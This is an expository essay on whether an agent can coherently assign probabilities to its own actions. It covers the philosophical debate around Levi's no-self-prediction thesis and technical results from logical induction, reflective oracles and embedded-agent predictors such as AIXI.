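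Levi has a different argument. Suppose the diner can pay $4 for a bet that pays $5 if she orders white. White with the bet is worth $11, white alone $10, red alone $6 and red with the bet $2, so she orders white and takes the bet. She would do the same at any price below $5, and at $5 she would break even on the bet. The most she would pay is therefore the full payout, so her betting rate for white is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will order white.

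Levi thinks that this would leave her with no decision to make, because an act that someone is certain she won't perform isn't an option for her. Red would stop being an option for the diner, as would every inferior option in every other decision, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He avoids this by giving up the probabilities. He sees no point in keeping them for some other purpose, because he thinks a probability is useful only for calculating expected values.

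The ban covers more than the options themselves. Levi allows people to assign probabilities to choices they will make later, so the blogger might seem entitled to a probability for including idea X while she is still choosing between Alice and Bob. But she also thinks that X goes into 90% of her posts for Alice and 10% of her posts for Bob. Suppose she gives X a probability of 0.5. A formula that Rabinowicz derives from the rules of probability then gives:

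P(Alice) = [P(X) − P(X given Bob)] / [P(X given Alice) − P(X given Bob)] = (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

She has ended up with a probability for one of her current options. To avoid this, she would also have to give up her probabilities for X and for anything else that her choice of audience makes more or less likely. A universal inductor can't obey the ban on probabilities for current options at all, because if one of its bits records such an option, it assigns that option a probability every day.

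### What the bets measure

Critics of the thesis mostly grant that these bets reveal no probability, but they see this as a flaw in the bets. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek says he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he expects the bet would keep him awake. The bet interferes with the event it was supposed to measure, but he had a probability before anyone offered it, and the diner may have one too.

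Rabinowicz adds that betting on an act isn't the same as deciding to do it. A diner who suspects she might order white anyway risks losing her $95, so Spohn's argument works only if she is certain that she will follow the bet with the order. Rabinowicz has a similar complaint about Levi's four options. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't be willing to accelerate if he isn't sure he will swerve. Likewise, we can't infer what the diner would pay for the bet alone from what she would pay for white and the bet together.

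Levi replied that the diner, as he had stipulated, controls the whole package, so there is no doubt that she will order white. He added that if she considers the bet by itself, she is no longer deliberating about the wine. He seems right about his own scenario, but a price of $5 then reflects her control over what she orders, and it is hard to see why anyone should also read it as a degree of belief.

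At least in principle, one kind of bet could reveal an agent's probability for a current option. In Rabinowicz's version, the agent commits to a bet with a given payout and price without any idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Since she doesn't know which side she will be on, the commitment gives her no reason to choose the option or avoid it. Suppose the bet pays $10 if she orders red, and her probability for ordering red is 0.3. At a price of $2, she would gain $1 on average by buying and lose $1 on average by selling. At $4, she would lose $1 on average by buying and gain $1 on average by selling. If she accepts only when neither side has an expected loss, she accepts only at $3, which shows that her probability is 3/10. Rabinowicz admits that people hardly ever have so little idea which side they will be on.

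### Whether such probabilities are any use

Spohn also had a simpler argument, which Hájek considers one of the most interesting for keeping prediction and decision apart. A decision-maker chooses the act she likes best, however probable she thinks it is, so there is no point in saying that she assigns it a probability.

One answer is that the diner probably already had an estimate of how likely she was to order red, since she could have formed one from past dinners before she started thinking about the wine. Starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against that estimate, so Rabinowicz asks why she should discard it if it does no harm. The estimate might even help her, since an option that looks unattractive and that she is very unlikely to choose deserves little of her time.

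Hájek adds cases in which people seem to make such judgements while deliberating. The diner can tell that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol. Someone torn between two university jobs hears that one dean has added $10,000 to the salary, and naturally thinks they are now more likely to take that job. Hájek also cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who models deliberation as a series of changes in these probabilities. The agent starts undecided, raises the probability of whichever options look better than her current mix of options, and repeats this until the probabilities settle.

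His reply to Levi matters most for the theory of inductors. The diner may be certain that she will choose rationally and still be uncertain what she will choose, because she hasn't yet worked out which choice is rational. An ideal reasoner would see the answer immediately and wouldn't need to deliberate. So agents who deliberate still have something to calculate, like a person who knows the program for a digit of π but hasn't run it. Logical inductors were built to assign probabilities in that position.

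The philosopher James Joyce also rejects the thesis. He thinks Levi measures belief in the wrong way and that no plausible account of free agency can do without beliefs about one's own acts. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) argues that these beliefs are so closely connected to the causes of the act that a deliberating agent can create new evidence about what she will do, which may outweigh older correlations. Yet Joyce doesn't think these beliefs can justify an act, and he calls it a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this".

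### How much of the thesis survives

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the thesis that doesn't depend on bets. DARC is Hájek's acronym for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. Hájek objects that a person's probabilities would have to vanish when she started deliberating and reappear when she finished. Liu and Price think this happens all the time. Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and nobody can yet say what it will be at teatime. Any reasoner who needs time to update will have gaps like this in her probabilities.

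An objector could say that the 75% is still stored in her head. Liu and Price agree that one can describe her this way, and think much of the dispute is about what people choose to call a credence. But they also have a deeper reason for a gap in the case of choice, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally look at the weather, not at your own mind. If the owner of a guesthouse asks whether you will have toast today, you likewise think about whether to have toast. Suppose she then asks whether you *expect* to order toast today. While you are still making up your mind, that is the same question. You could answer it as a forecaster, by counting the mornings on which you have had toast, but then you would have stopped deliberating. Liu and Price think deliberation excludes looking at yourself in this way, but doesn't exclude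 knowing what you will do because you have decided to do it. Nor do they think a phone that predicted your order would be a counterexample, because the phone takes no responsibility for the choice.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) argues that the thesis holds if credences are defined through betting, as in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, but fails under a trivial extension of that model. It also argues that Joyce and Levi agree about more than they realise.

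A case from Hieronymi suggests that this still concedes too much to the thesis. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgement, so she is sure too. But she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend says she will come to see them. As she works through them and the case for adopting gets stronger, she has no need to suspend her confidence in her friend, which if anything grows. She holds an evidence-based prediction of her decision while she is still deliberating, and she doesn't seem irrational or confused. Liu and Price could say that she sets the prediction aside whenever she turns to the reasons, but even then she hasn't lost it.

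Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek attacked the wrong target and that the more plausible thesis concerns whether it is rational, when deciding what to do, to consider evidence about what one is likely to do. Some uses of that evidence do look bad. Hieronymi discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen White, in which Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he betrays it now, while doing so will impress a popular crowd. White objects that Pierre treats his own weakness as an opportunity. But White accepts Pierre's reasoning if he tells someone now because he expects to blurt the secret out later, when it would do his friend far more damage, even though this relies on the same sort of prediction.

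So the no-self-prediction thesis fails as a general claim about which probabilities an agent can have. It holds if probabilities are defined as betting rates, and perhaps if "deliberating" means refusing to treat oneself as something to forecast, but nobody has to adopt either definition. It is still true that an act's being probable is not in itself a reason to do it, and Joyce and Levi can both accept this narrower claim. The probability may still matter indirectly, for example if leaning towards an act is evidence that the act will turn out badly. The narrower claim fits well with separation of roles, and it lets an inductor assign probabilities to the options of the agent that uses it.

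### When the belief changes the fact

Garrabrant raised a different worry in 2018, that the usual arguments for probability theory may not apply to an agent's beliefs about its own actions. Those arguments assume that believing something doesn't affect whether it is true.

One such argument is about accuracy. Suppose the dieter from earlier gives a probability of 0.45 to eating the cake and 0.05 to leaving it. These should add up to 1. Her error can be measured as the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't). Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 would give her a smaller error whether she eats the cake or not. The usual case for obeying the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them could have had a smaller error in every possible world.

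| Eat, leave | Error if she eats | Error if she leaves it | What she then does | Her actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.05 | 0.305 | 1.105 | eats | 0.305 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 | leaves it | 0.98 |

But this dieter eats the cake when her probability of eating it is below one half, and leaves it otherwise. If she moves to the "better" probabilities, she no longer eats the cake, and her error more than triples. The new probabilities win within each column, but adopting them moves her from one column to the other. (The figures are invented, but they show the assumption that Garrabrant has in mind.)

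Garrabrant sorts facts by their place in a network of arrows, each running from something to whatever it influences. The agent is one point in this network. A fact is in the agent's past if a path of arrows leads from it to the agent, and in the agent's future if a path leads from the agent to it. If there is no path either way, the fact is "space-like separated" from the agent, a term he borrows from physics, where it describes two events too far apart for any signal to pass between them. But his network represents dependence, so an ancient event that has no effect on the agent's observations or on how it reasons counts as space-like separated, not as past.

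In this scheme, an agent observes its past, so it needs no probabilities there. It controls its future, though not always in a way it would like, as the dieter shows. It uses probability theory for everything else. One commenter objected that people are often unsure about the past, for example when someone flips a coin in front of them and covers it. Garrabrant would divide this into two facts. The flip is in the observer's past, while the side that came up is space-like separated from the observer. He admits that the question of whether facts can always be divided this way is complicated.

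He suggests this may be why logical inductors, which can assign probabilities to sentences about their own probabilities, don't seem entirely Bayesian to him. Their construction fits the suggestion, because searching for a fixed point is a different procedure from starting with fixed odds and updating on evidence.

The same commenter had two further objections. The first was that most of the future doesn't depend on what anyone believes, including the date on which the Sun will swallow the Earth. This objection fails because no path leads from a person's beliefs to the Sun's expansion, so Garrabrant wouldn't place that event in the person's future. The second objection, which is better, was that where beliefs do make a difference, a Bayesian can include the agent in the model. Someone watching the dieter could build a model in which she eats the cake whenever her probability is below one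 half. After learning her probability, the observer could predict her perfectly using only ordinary probability theory.

The dieter could use the same model, but her map has no fixed point, so whichever probability she picked, the model's prediction would differ from it. Modelling the agent therefore solves the observer's problem but not the agent's. This doesn't show that her probabilities should break the usual rules, and the commenter pointed out that one can derive those rules from logic without mentioning time or accuracy. But the rules require only that her two probabilities add up to 1, which doesn't help her choose the numbers in a case like this.

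## The case that an inductor can predict itself without paradox

The dieter has no number to settle on, even though she knows exactly how her behaviour depends on her prediction, but a logical inductor in her position does settle on one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove theorems about what an inductor comes to believe about its own present and future probabilities. These theorems make up most of the case that a predictor can predict itself.

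All of them require the inductor to work over a theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that can describe computer programs. Because the inductor's prices are the output of a program, the theory then has sentences about those prices, such as "the price of φ on day 100 is above 0.7". A universal inductor starts without axioms, so it first has to be conditioned on those of arithmetic.

The theorems also concern sequences of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write out quickly. This condition is mild because writing a sentence is much easier than finding out whether it is true. For example, a program can quickly write "the price of φ on day 1,000 is above 0.7", but calculating that price would take an extremely long time.

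Finally, the theorems hold in the limit. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the inductor stays within it, but the theorems don't bound how late that day comes, so they guarantee nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day.

### Knowing today's prices

The introspection theorem covers the inductor's beliefs about its current prices. Let φₙ be the sentence of interest on day n, and let ψₙ be the sentence "today's price of φₙ is between 0.6 and 0.8". If the price of φₙ is 0.7, the inductor learns to price ψₙ close to 1. If the price of φₙ is 0.9, it learns to price ψₙ close to 0. The theorem may not apply when the price of φₙ is very near 0.6 or 0.8, such as 0.799 or 0.801, but the width of these exceptional ranges shrinks towards zero as n grows.

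The proof relies on traders being able to respond to the day's prices. A trader can buy ψₙ whenever the price of φₙ is well between 0.6 and 0.8, without knowing how the inductor arrived at that price. Each purchase pays $1 once the deductive process has run the inductor's program and confirmed the price. If ψₙ stayed cheap on such days, the trader could keep making a profit forever. The gap near 0.6 and 0.8 comes from the continuity requirement, since a trader has to reduce its order gradually as the price of φₙ approaches 0.8, for example.

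A companion theorem shows that the inductor's expected value for its own current price converges to the actual price. Both theorems resemble Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 principle that someone who knows something also knows that she knows it.

### A sentence about its own price

Self-knowledge of this kind invites paradox. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below p", where p is some fraction between 0 and 1. Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves, guarantees that arithmetic contains such sentences. They are relatives of "this sentence is false", and even closer relatives of the puzzle about a prisoner who will be hanged on a day when he doesn't expect it. With p at 0.8, trading goes like this:

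| Price on day n | χₙ is | Who profits | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | true | buyers | $0.40 |
| $0.79 | true | buyers | $0.21 |
| $0.80 | false | sellers | $0.80 |
| $0.81 | false | sellers | $0.81 |
| $0.95 | false | sellers | $0.95 |

Suppose the price were below 0.75 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the deductive process to prove the sentence, collect at least 25 cents in profit, and then look for the next such day. It would never risk more than $1, and its profits would grow without limit. If the price were above 0.85 on infinitely many days, another trader could sell a share on such a day, wait for the bet to settle, and then repeat. It would receive at least 85 cents each time and never have to pay out. The logical induction criterion rules out both traders. The same argument works for any distance from 0.8, however small,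 so the price of χₙ on day n converges to 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result paradox resistance.

It is less obvious why traders can't profit at prices very close to 0.8, since the table shows that the profit per share doesn't shrink there. A share at 79 cents is still worth more than its price, and a share at 81 cents is still worthless. This is the falling step from the discussion of the prediction-action map. It still has no fixed point, so no price equals what the share turns out to be worth.

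Traders' orders must vary continuously with price, and this protects the inductor. A trader that buys at 0.79 and sells at 0.81 must place an order of zero at some price in between. Suppose that between those prices it buys 100(0.8 − q) shares at price q, where a negative number means selling. If it were the only trader, the inductor could post 0.8 every day and the trader would do nothing.

But then every χₙ would be false, and a second trader could sell half a share every day for a profit of 40 cents. With both traders, the total order is 100(0.8 − q) − 0.5, which is zero at a price of 0.795. At that price χₙ is true, so the second trader loses about 10 cents. To make money, it would need to predict on which days the price will fall just above 0.8 and on which just below. Selling every day gains about 80 cents a share when χₙ is false and loses about 20 cents when it is true, so it breaks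 even if 80% of the sentences are true, as does buying every day. These traders are invented, but the algorithm balances real ones in the same way. As traders with sharper strategies join, the price has to stay closer to 0.8, and which side it falls on has to look random to all of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to having a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if you become confident that it is false, it becomes true. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it below 80% or not.

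This fits with the introspection theorem because of the gap at the edges. Whether χₙ is true depends on whether the inductor's price is below 0.8, and the price is so near 0.8 that the theorem doesn't guarantee a clear answer. If the inductor knew that its price was exactly 0.8, the paradox would return, because it would also be certain that χₙ was false, and the price should then have been 0. So the inductor stays consistent by being slightly unsure of its own probabilities. Reflective oracles avoid the same paradox by randomising. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that continuity is a general way for reasoners with limited computing time to avoid such paradoxes.

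### Trusting tomorrow's prices

An agent also has to predict what it will think later. The theorems about this use a rule for how far ahead to look, which can be any rule that takes day n to a later day and isn't too slow to calculate, such as 2n, n² or 2ⁿ.

In the limit, an inductor's price for a sentence today matches the price it expects to assign later. If it considers 0.9 and 0.3 equally likely as next month's price for φ, its price today is the average, 0.6. If today's price were reliably lower than the expected later price, a trader could keep buying early and selling late for a profit. So if the blogger's inductor expects that next week it will give a probability of 0.8 to her including idea X, it already gives about 0.8 today. Ordinary Bayesian reasoners have the same property when they expect new observations, but a logical inductor also has it when it expects only to have thought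 for longer.

The self-trust theorem shows that even if an inductor currently gives φ a low probability, it gives φ a probability of at least about 0.95 conditional on its own later price for φ being above 0.95. It treats its later prices as better informed than its present ones, much as Hieronymi's woman who is thinking about adoption treats her friend's confidence as a good guide to a decision she hasn't made yet. This degree of self-trust is notable because logicians have known since the 1930s that a formal proof system can't have strong forms of trust in itself.

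The self-trust theorem would be false if it were stated too simply. For some later day, consider the sentence "my price for this sentence on that day will be below 0.5". The sentence is false if the later price is 0.5 or more, so conditional on a later price of exactly 0.5, the inductor gives it a probability near 0. Conditional on a later price extremely close to 0.5, however, the inductor gives it a probability of about 0.5. The theorem therefore uses a gradual condition, under which a later price barely above the threshold counts only in part. This lets an inductor trust its later beliefs in general and still recognise when a paradox will affect them.

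### The agent that goes to the beach

In a July 2020 talk, *What would I do?*, Garrabrant used the construction behind the paradoxical sentence to build an agent. It goes left if its logical inductor gives "left" a probability below 1/2, and goes right otherwise. Suppose left means going to the beach and right means staying home. Each morning, the agent looks up the price of "the agent goes to the beach today", goes if the price is below 1/2, and stays home otherwise. Since the agent is a program, the deductive process can eventually run it and prove what it did, so the sentence about the beach is another version of the paradoxical sentence, with p = 1/2.

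The price therefore converges to 1/2. If it didn't, a trader could profit forever, as before, by betting that the agent would go to the beach when the price was too low, or that it would stay at home when the price was too high.

The inductor learns the whole prediction-action map and is uncertain only about which side of 1/2 today's price is on. "The agent goes to the beach today exactly if today's price is below 1/2" is a theorem on every day, so the inductor learns to price it close to $1. The agent's code compares the exact price with 1/2, so if the price is 0.4999997, the agent goes to the beach, even though the inductor's probability for "today's price is below 1/2" is about 1/2.

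The agent can conclude from a forecast of 1/2 that its trips have no pattern that an efficient bettor could exploit. It can also conclude that the share of days it spends at the beach comes as close as you like to one half infinitely many times, even if you count only Mondays or any other set of days that is easy to compute. But the share need not settle at one half. Garrabrant points out that the agent might make the same choice an enormous number of times in a row. Proving what the agent did on a given day can take so long that the run ends before any trader has learned from its first day. If 1,000 beach days in a row followed the first 111 days, the share would reach at least 90%. The share does converge to one half if you count only days spaced so far apart that the outcome of each is known before the next.

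The forecast doesn't help the agent judge whether going to the beach is a good idea. The agent's rule doesn't refer to the weather or to what else it could do with the day. Garrabrant presents the rule as a substitute for tossing a coin, and replacing 1/2 with another value of p gives a biased coin. Levi thought that unconditional probabilities for one's own options had no useful role in deliberation. This agent does use one, but to pick an option at random rather than to judge which option is better.

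### The same forecast from outside

As with the dieter, an outside observer can do much better. Anyone who works out the inductor's price for day n can predict with certainty whether the agent will go to the beach, as long as the agent doesn't base its choice on the observer's forecast. Under that condition, the observer's prediction-action map is flat. The inductor eventually becomes an observer too, because once the deductive process has proved what happened on day n, the price of that day's sentence goes to $0 or $1. But on the day itself, the inductor's forecast of one half leaves it with about one bit of surprise, every day, forever, while the observer has none.

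*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) presents the contrast as a puzzle about a rebel called Bob. Researchers ask a machine that predicts people's behavior what Bob will do if he sees its prediction. Bob will try to do the opposite, so either the machine is wrong or Bob fails to rebel. A wrong prediction seems to conflict with the idea that, given enough information, one can always predict what an agent will do, while a failure to rebel seems to conflict with Bob's freedom to choose. The same puzzle arises if Bob is his own prediction machine.

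The beach example suggests that the machine's failure is less troubling than it looks. If the machine can answer with probabilities, it can give one very close to 1/2, and no efficient bettor will get rich by betting against it. Bob can defeat any definite forecast he sees, but a second machine whose forecasts were hidden from him could still be right every time. The limit applies to forecasts that are inputs to the act they describe, and it would apply even to an agent whose every act was determined in advance.

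### When the forecast makes itself true

Reversing the rule gives an agent like Demski's robot. This agent goes to the gym on day n exactly when its inductor gives that a probability above 1/2. At any price above 1/2 the agent goes, so buyers profit unless the price is $1. At any price of 1/2 or less it stays home, so sellers profit unless the price is $0. At either $1 or $0, a share is worth exactly what it costs.

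The algorithm that sets the prices can end up at a price of 0 or 1. Suppose the only trader buys 4(q − 0.5) shares at price q. Starting from a price of 1, the algorithm's adjustment gives 3, which it cuts back to 1. Starting from 0, it gets −2, which it raises to 0. Both prices are fixed points, and so is 1/2, where the trader doesn't trade. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but doesn't determine which one the algorithm should use, so the price may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the order in which the algorithm tries fractions.

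The difference can also last forever. Suppose that every morning a deductive process outputs, along with its usual theorems, the sentence "the agent goes to the gym today", and that an inductor prices sentences at $1 once they are output. The agent sees the price and goes, so the sentence was true, and running the agent's program proves it. Now suppose that another process outputs every morning that the agent stays at home, and that its inductor prices "the agent goes to the gym today" at $0. The agent stays at home, so this process also outputs only theorems. Both inductors start from the axioms of arithmetic and both can meet the criterion, yet they make opposite predictions about what their agents will do. This is possible because the criterion concerns whether traders can make money and does not depend on which outcome the agent would prefer.

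In the beach example, the criterion leads every inductor to the same forecast, but that forecast is nearly useless for predicting what the agent will do today. The criterion doesn't determine the forecast in the gym example, though the forecast there can be almost certain and correct.

### What coherence shows

These results count heavily against the claim that an agent can't have coherent probabilities for its own acts. A logical inductor has such probabilities on the day of the act, the agent uses them to act, and no contradiction follows. The weak version of the no-self-prediction thesis, which forbids only the probabilities 0 and 1, is not much more plausible, because the price for the gym can be exactly $1 and the agent's rule still works just as well.

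Defenders of the thesis can reply that neither agent deliberates, because each just applies a one-line rule to a number. Liu and Price already deny that a phone that predicts your breakfast order is a counterexample to their view, and they could say the same here. Garrabrant and colleagues don't present their algorithm as a way of making decisions. The theorems remove one possible ground for the thesis, the suspicion that a probability for one's own act must undermine itself. Someone who thinks, like Levi, that such probabilities are merely useless for judging one's options can accept every theorem.

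### Whether a forecast is a reason

The more serious objection is that a forecast can be coherent without being a reason to do anything. Hieronymi writes that "no amount of knowing amounts to deciding". The neuroscientists' chip left her certain that she would go for a walk, but she still had to decide to go, and for that she needed a reason to walk rather than evidence that she would.

Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives a more ordinary example. A friend has come into some money, and you ask what he will do with it. He says he will probably gamble it away at the track. You suggest saving it or repairing his house, and he agrees that either would be better. But he says you missed the point, because he was only predicting what he would do, as anyone who knows him would. White thinks something is wrong with this attitude, because the friend is speculating about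 what is his to decide. He regards this as a form of what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

A logical inductor could confirm everything the friend says about himself. Suppose he gambled away nine of every ten past windfalls, with no pattern that anyone could exploit. The inductor would learn to assign a probability of about 0.9 to his doing it again. That forecast would be well supported, and he would still have to decide what to do. The gym-goer is in a similar position, except that its forecast also causes the act. A forecast of 0.99 sends it to the gym but doesn't make going worthwhile.

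Self-prediction can still be relevant to deciding. Hieronymi's tennis player might throw a match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength. Hieronymi also discusses Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature who has good reason to write a review but expects never to get round to it. If he can't find a way to make himself write it, he should decline the invitation. In both cases the forecast helps to show what each option would lead to, but the reason for the choice is something else, such as the value of the saved strength. An inductor could provide the forecast for such reasoning without violating separation of roles.

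An agent can still control an outcome that has been confidently forecast. Unlike the inherited disease in Hieronymi's example, the friend's bet at the track depends on what he decides. The bet may be nearly certain, but only because he is nearly certain to decide to make it. If he started saving his windfalls instead, the inductor would eventually learn to predict that, and the theorems about its self-knowledge would still hold.

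## The case for predicting oneself as part of the world

A logical inductor can predict its own actions without contradiction, but the beach-goer and the gym-goer just apply a fixed rule to the prediction. Researchers have also studied agents that choose whatever they expect to turn out best, and asked what these agents would gain by also predicting themselves.

The case begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI uses a version of Solomonoff's mixture to predict what it will observe, and how much reward it will get, after each possible series of actions. It then follows the best plan. It treats its own actions only as inputs to this calculation, like button presses in a video game, and has no beliefs about the agent that chooses them.

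*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a case where this goes wrong. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose a visit to such a room is worth 10 if the robot does its job and −10 if it misbehaves, and it has misbehaved on eight of its ten visits (the figures are invented). A robot that predicted its behaviour from this record would value another visit at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 and stay out. AIXI values the visit at 10 because it plans to do the job properly once it is inside, and it makes the same plan every time. Professor Procrastinate would make the same mistake if he accepted the review because he planned to write it.

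### Why the mixture has no grain of truth about itself

The obvious remedy is for the mixture to predict the whole history, including the actions. Its predictions will converge to the true probabilities if it has a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive weight to the process that produces the data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls such a process a universe. A universe includes both the agent and its surroundings, so the mixture has a grain of truth only if one of its hypotheses correctly describes how the agent chooses.

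Solomonoff's mixture doesn't meet this condition for an agent that plans with it, because the agent acts on ratios of the mixture's probabilities, and the agent's behaviour generally falls outside the mixture's class of hypotheses. Wyeth notes that predictions can fail to converge after some unfortunate sequences of actions, though it isn't known whether AIXI would ever take them.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. The dieter eats the cake whenever her probability of eating it is below one half. Suppose she starts with two equally weighted hypotheses, that she eats it on 20% of days and that she eats it on 60% of days. Her forecast for the first day is 0.4, so she will eat it. Neither hypothesis describes someone who reacts to forecasts, so she adds a third, that she will do whatever the old forecast would lead her to do, and weights all three equally. The new hypothesis gives probability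 1 to her eating the cake, so the forecast rises to (0.2 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.6, and she doesn't eat it. The new hypothesis was right about what she would have done under the old forecast, but adding it changed the forecast and therefore what she did.

Meulemans and colleagues describe the same circularity for two agents that predict each other. If the first agent adds the second's policy to its hypotheses, its best policy may change, which would make the second agent's hypotheses out of date. To solve this, the set of hypotheses must already contain the agents that reason with it.

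More computing power doesn't solve the problem either. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why ordinary oracles aren't enough. A program with a strong enough oracle can compute the mixture's predictions. But programs with that oracle also express new hypotheses, and none of them can compute the best predictor for the larger class. The same is true of every stronger ordinary oracle.

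### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, escape from this regress with an oracle that randomises some of its answers. Programs can toss coins, and they can ask the oracle questions of the form "Is the probability that program T returns 1 greater than p?" T may consult the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if its answers satisfy the following conditions for every T that is certain to finish and return 0 or 1:

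- If T returns 1 with a probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If T returns 1 with a probability less than p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

The last condition handles the falling step. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, and returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. As with the dieter, either definite answer would make itself wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the last condition then allows any mix of answers. No other mix works. For example, if the oracle said yes 40% of the time, the program would return 1 with probability 0.6, so the oracle should have said yes every time.

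On a graph, the falling step has no fixed point because it jumps over the diagonal, where the prediction equals the outcome. A reflective oracle may answer with any probability at the threshold, which fills the jump with a vertical segment. That segment crosses the diagonal, so a consistent answer exists. The oracle keeps the sharp threshold and randomises there, whereas logical inductors avoid the problem by making traders respond gradually to prices.

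For a finite list of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues derive the oracle from game theory. They assign each question to a player, who picks yes or no. The payoff for no is p. The payoff for yes is the probability that the program returns 1, given how all the players are answering. Extra players supply independent answers in case a program queries the oracle with the same question more than once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random ones, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In equilibrium, a player picks yes if the program's probability is above p, picks no if it is below p, and randomises only if the two payoffs are equal, which are the three conditions above. John Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, so the oracle exists. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that a single oracle can satisfy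 the conditions for all questions at once.

There can be more than one reflective oracle. Demski's robot corresponds to a program that asks the oracle the same question about itself and returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is consistent for the oracle to always answer yes, always answer no, or give each answer half the time. The robot's motor could therefore always run or never run, depending on the oracle.

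An agent can also use the oracle to choose. Suppose action 0 has utility 0.20 and action 1 has utility 0.15. The agent writes a helper program that returns 1 with probability (0.15 − 0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.475, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. The oracle answers yes if action 1 is better and no if action 0 is better, and it may randomise if they are equally good. When several such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, even though each treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment. Each agent asks about the consequences of its actions, so it still has no forecast of its own choice.

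### A predictor that belongs to its own class

With a reflective oracle, Solomonoff induction can use a new class of hypotheses, consisting of every program that consults the oracle and predicts the next bit from the bits so far. Some of these programs can run forever without printing a bit. If a program prints 1 with probability 0.35, prints 0 with probability 0.25, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns 1 a fixed probability between 0.35 and 0.75, and assigns 0 the rest. This turns every program into a proper probability distribution.

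The class contains a predictor that dominates every member of the class, including itself. An agent that plans with this predictor can run on the same oracle, so the class also includes universes that contain that agent. Fallenstein, Leike and others first used this to solve the grain-of-truth problem for agents like AIXI, which treat their actions as inputs. In 2025, Wyeth and co-authors made the construction more rigorous and gave the algorithm for the dominating predictor that Kusum uses. They also showed that an agent that predicts its own policy can have a grain of truth about that policy.

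Kusum shows that this predictor can learn part of a pattern without being able to predict the rest. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no pattern that a program could produce, even with the oracle. Then no hypothesis in the class describes the whole sequence. But programs can look up the predictor's own forecasts, so the class contains a hybrid hypothesis that predicts a repeat of the previous bit at even positions and copies those forecasts at odd positions. The hybrid and the predictor do equally well on the odd bits, and the predictor dominates the hybrid, so the predictor's total extra loss on the even bits stays bounded however long the sequence gets. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the even-bit pattern unless its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

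An agent's actions are also bits in its history. By the same argument, the predictor can learn the agent's policy if that policy is computable with the oracle, even when no hypothesis in the class describes the agent's environment.

### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative in which programs ask about the predictor's forecasts instead of one another's outputs. Their predictor is again a weighted sum:

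ρ(x) = Σ w(T) · T(x)

The sum runs over programs T that print bits, T(x) is the probability that T's output begins with the string x, and the weights w(T) can favour simpler programs, as Solomonoff's do. While it runs, a program may query whether the probability that ρ assigns to the next bit being b, after history h, is greater than p. The answer is yes if it is greater, no if it is less, and possibly random if they are equal. The mixture depends on these answers, because they affect what the programs print, and the answers depend on the mixture. A reflective universal inductor is a mixture that is consistent with the answers its programs receive. Meulemans and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.16) that one exists for any positive weights that a program can approximate from below, including Solomonoff's. It isn't a universal inductor in Garrabrant's sense, since no program can compute it and its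 definition doesn't involve traders.

A small version with three programs shows how it works. Let 1 mean that someone eats the cake on a given day, and 0 that they don't. One program always outputs 1, another always outputs 0, and the third, the dieter, outputs 0 if the forecast probability of eating is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The starting weights in the first row are invented, and the later rows show what happens if the dieter is the real process and outputs 1 on the first day.

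| Days so far | Always eats | Never eats | Dieter | Forecast of eating | Dieter's actual chance of eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| eats | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
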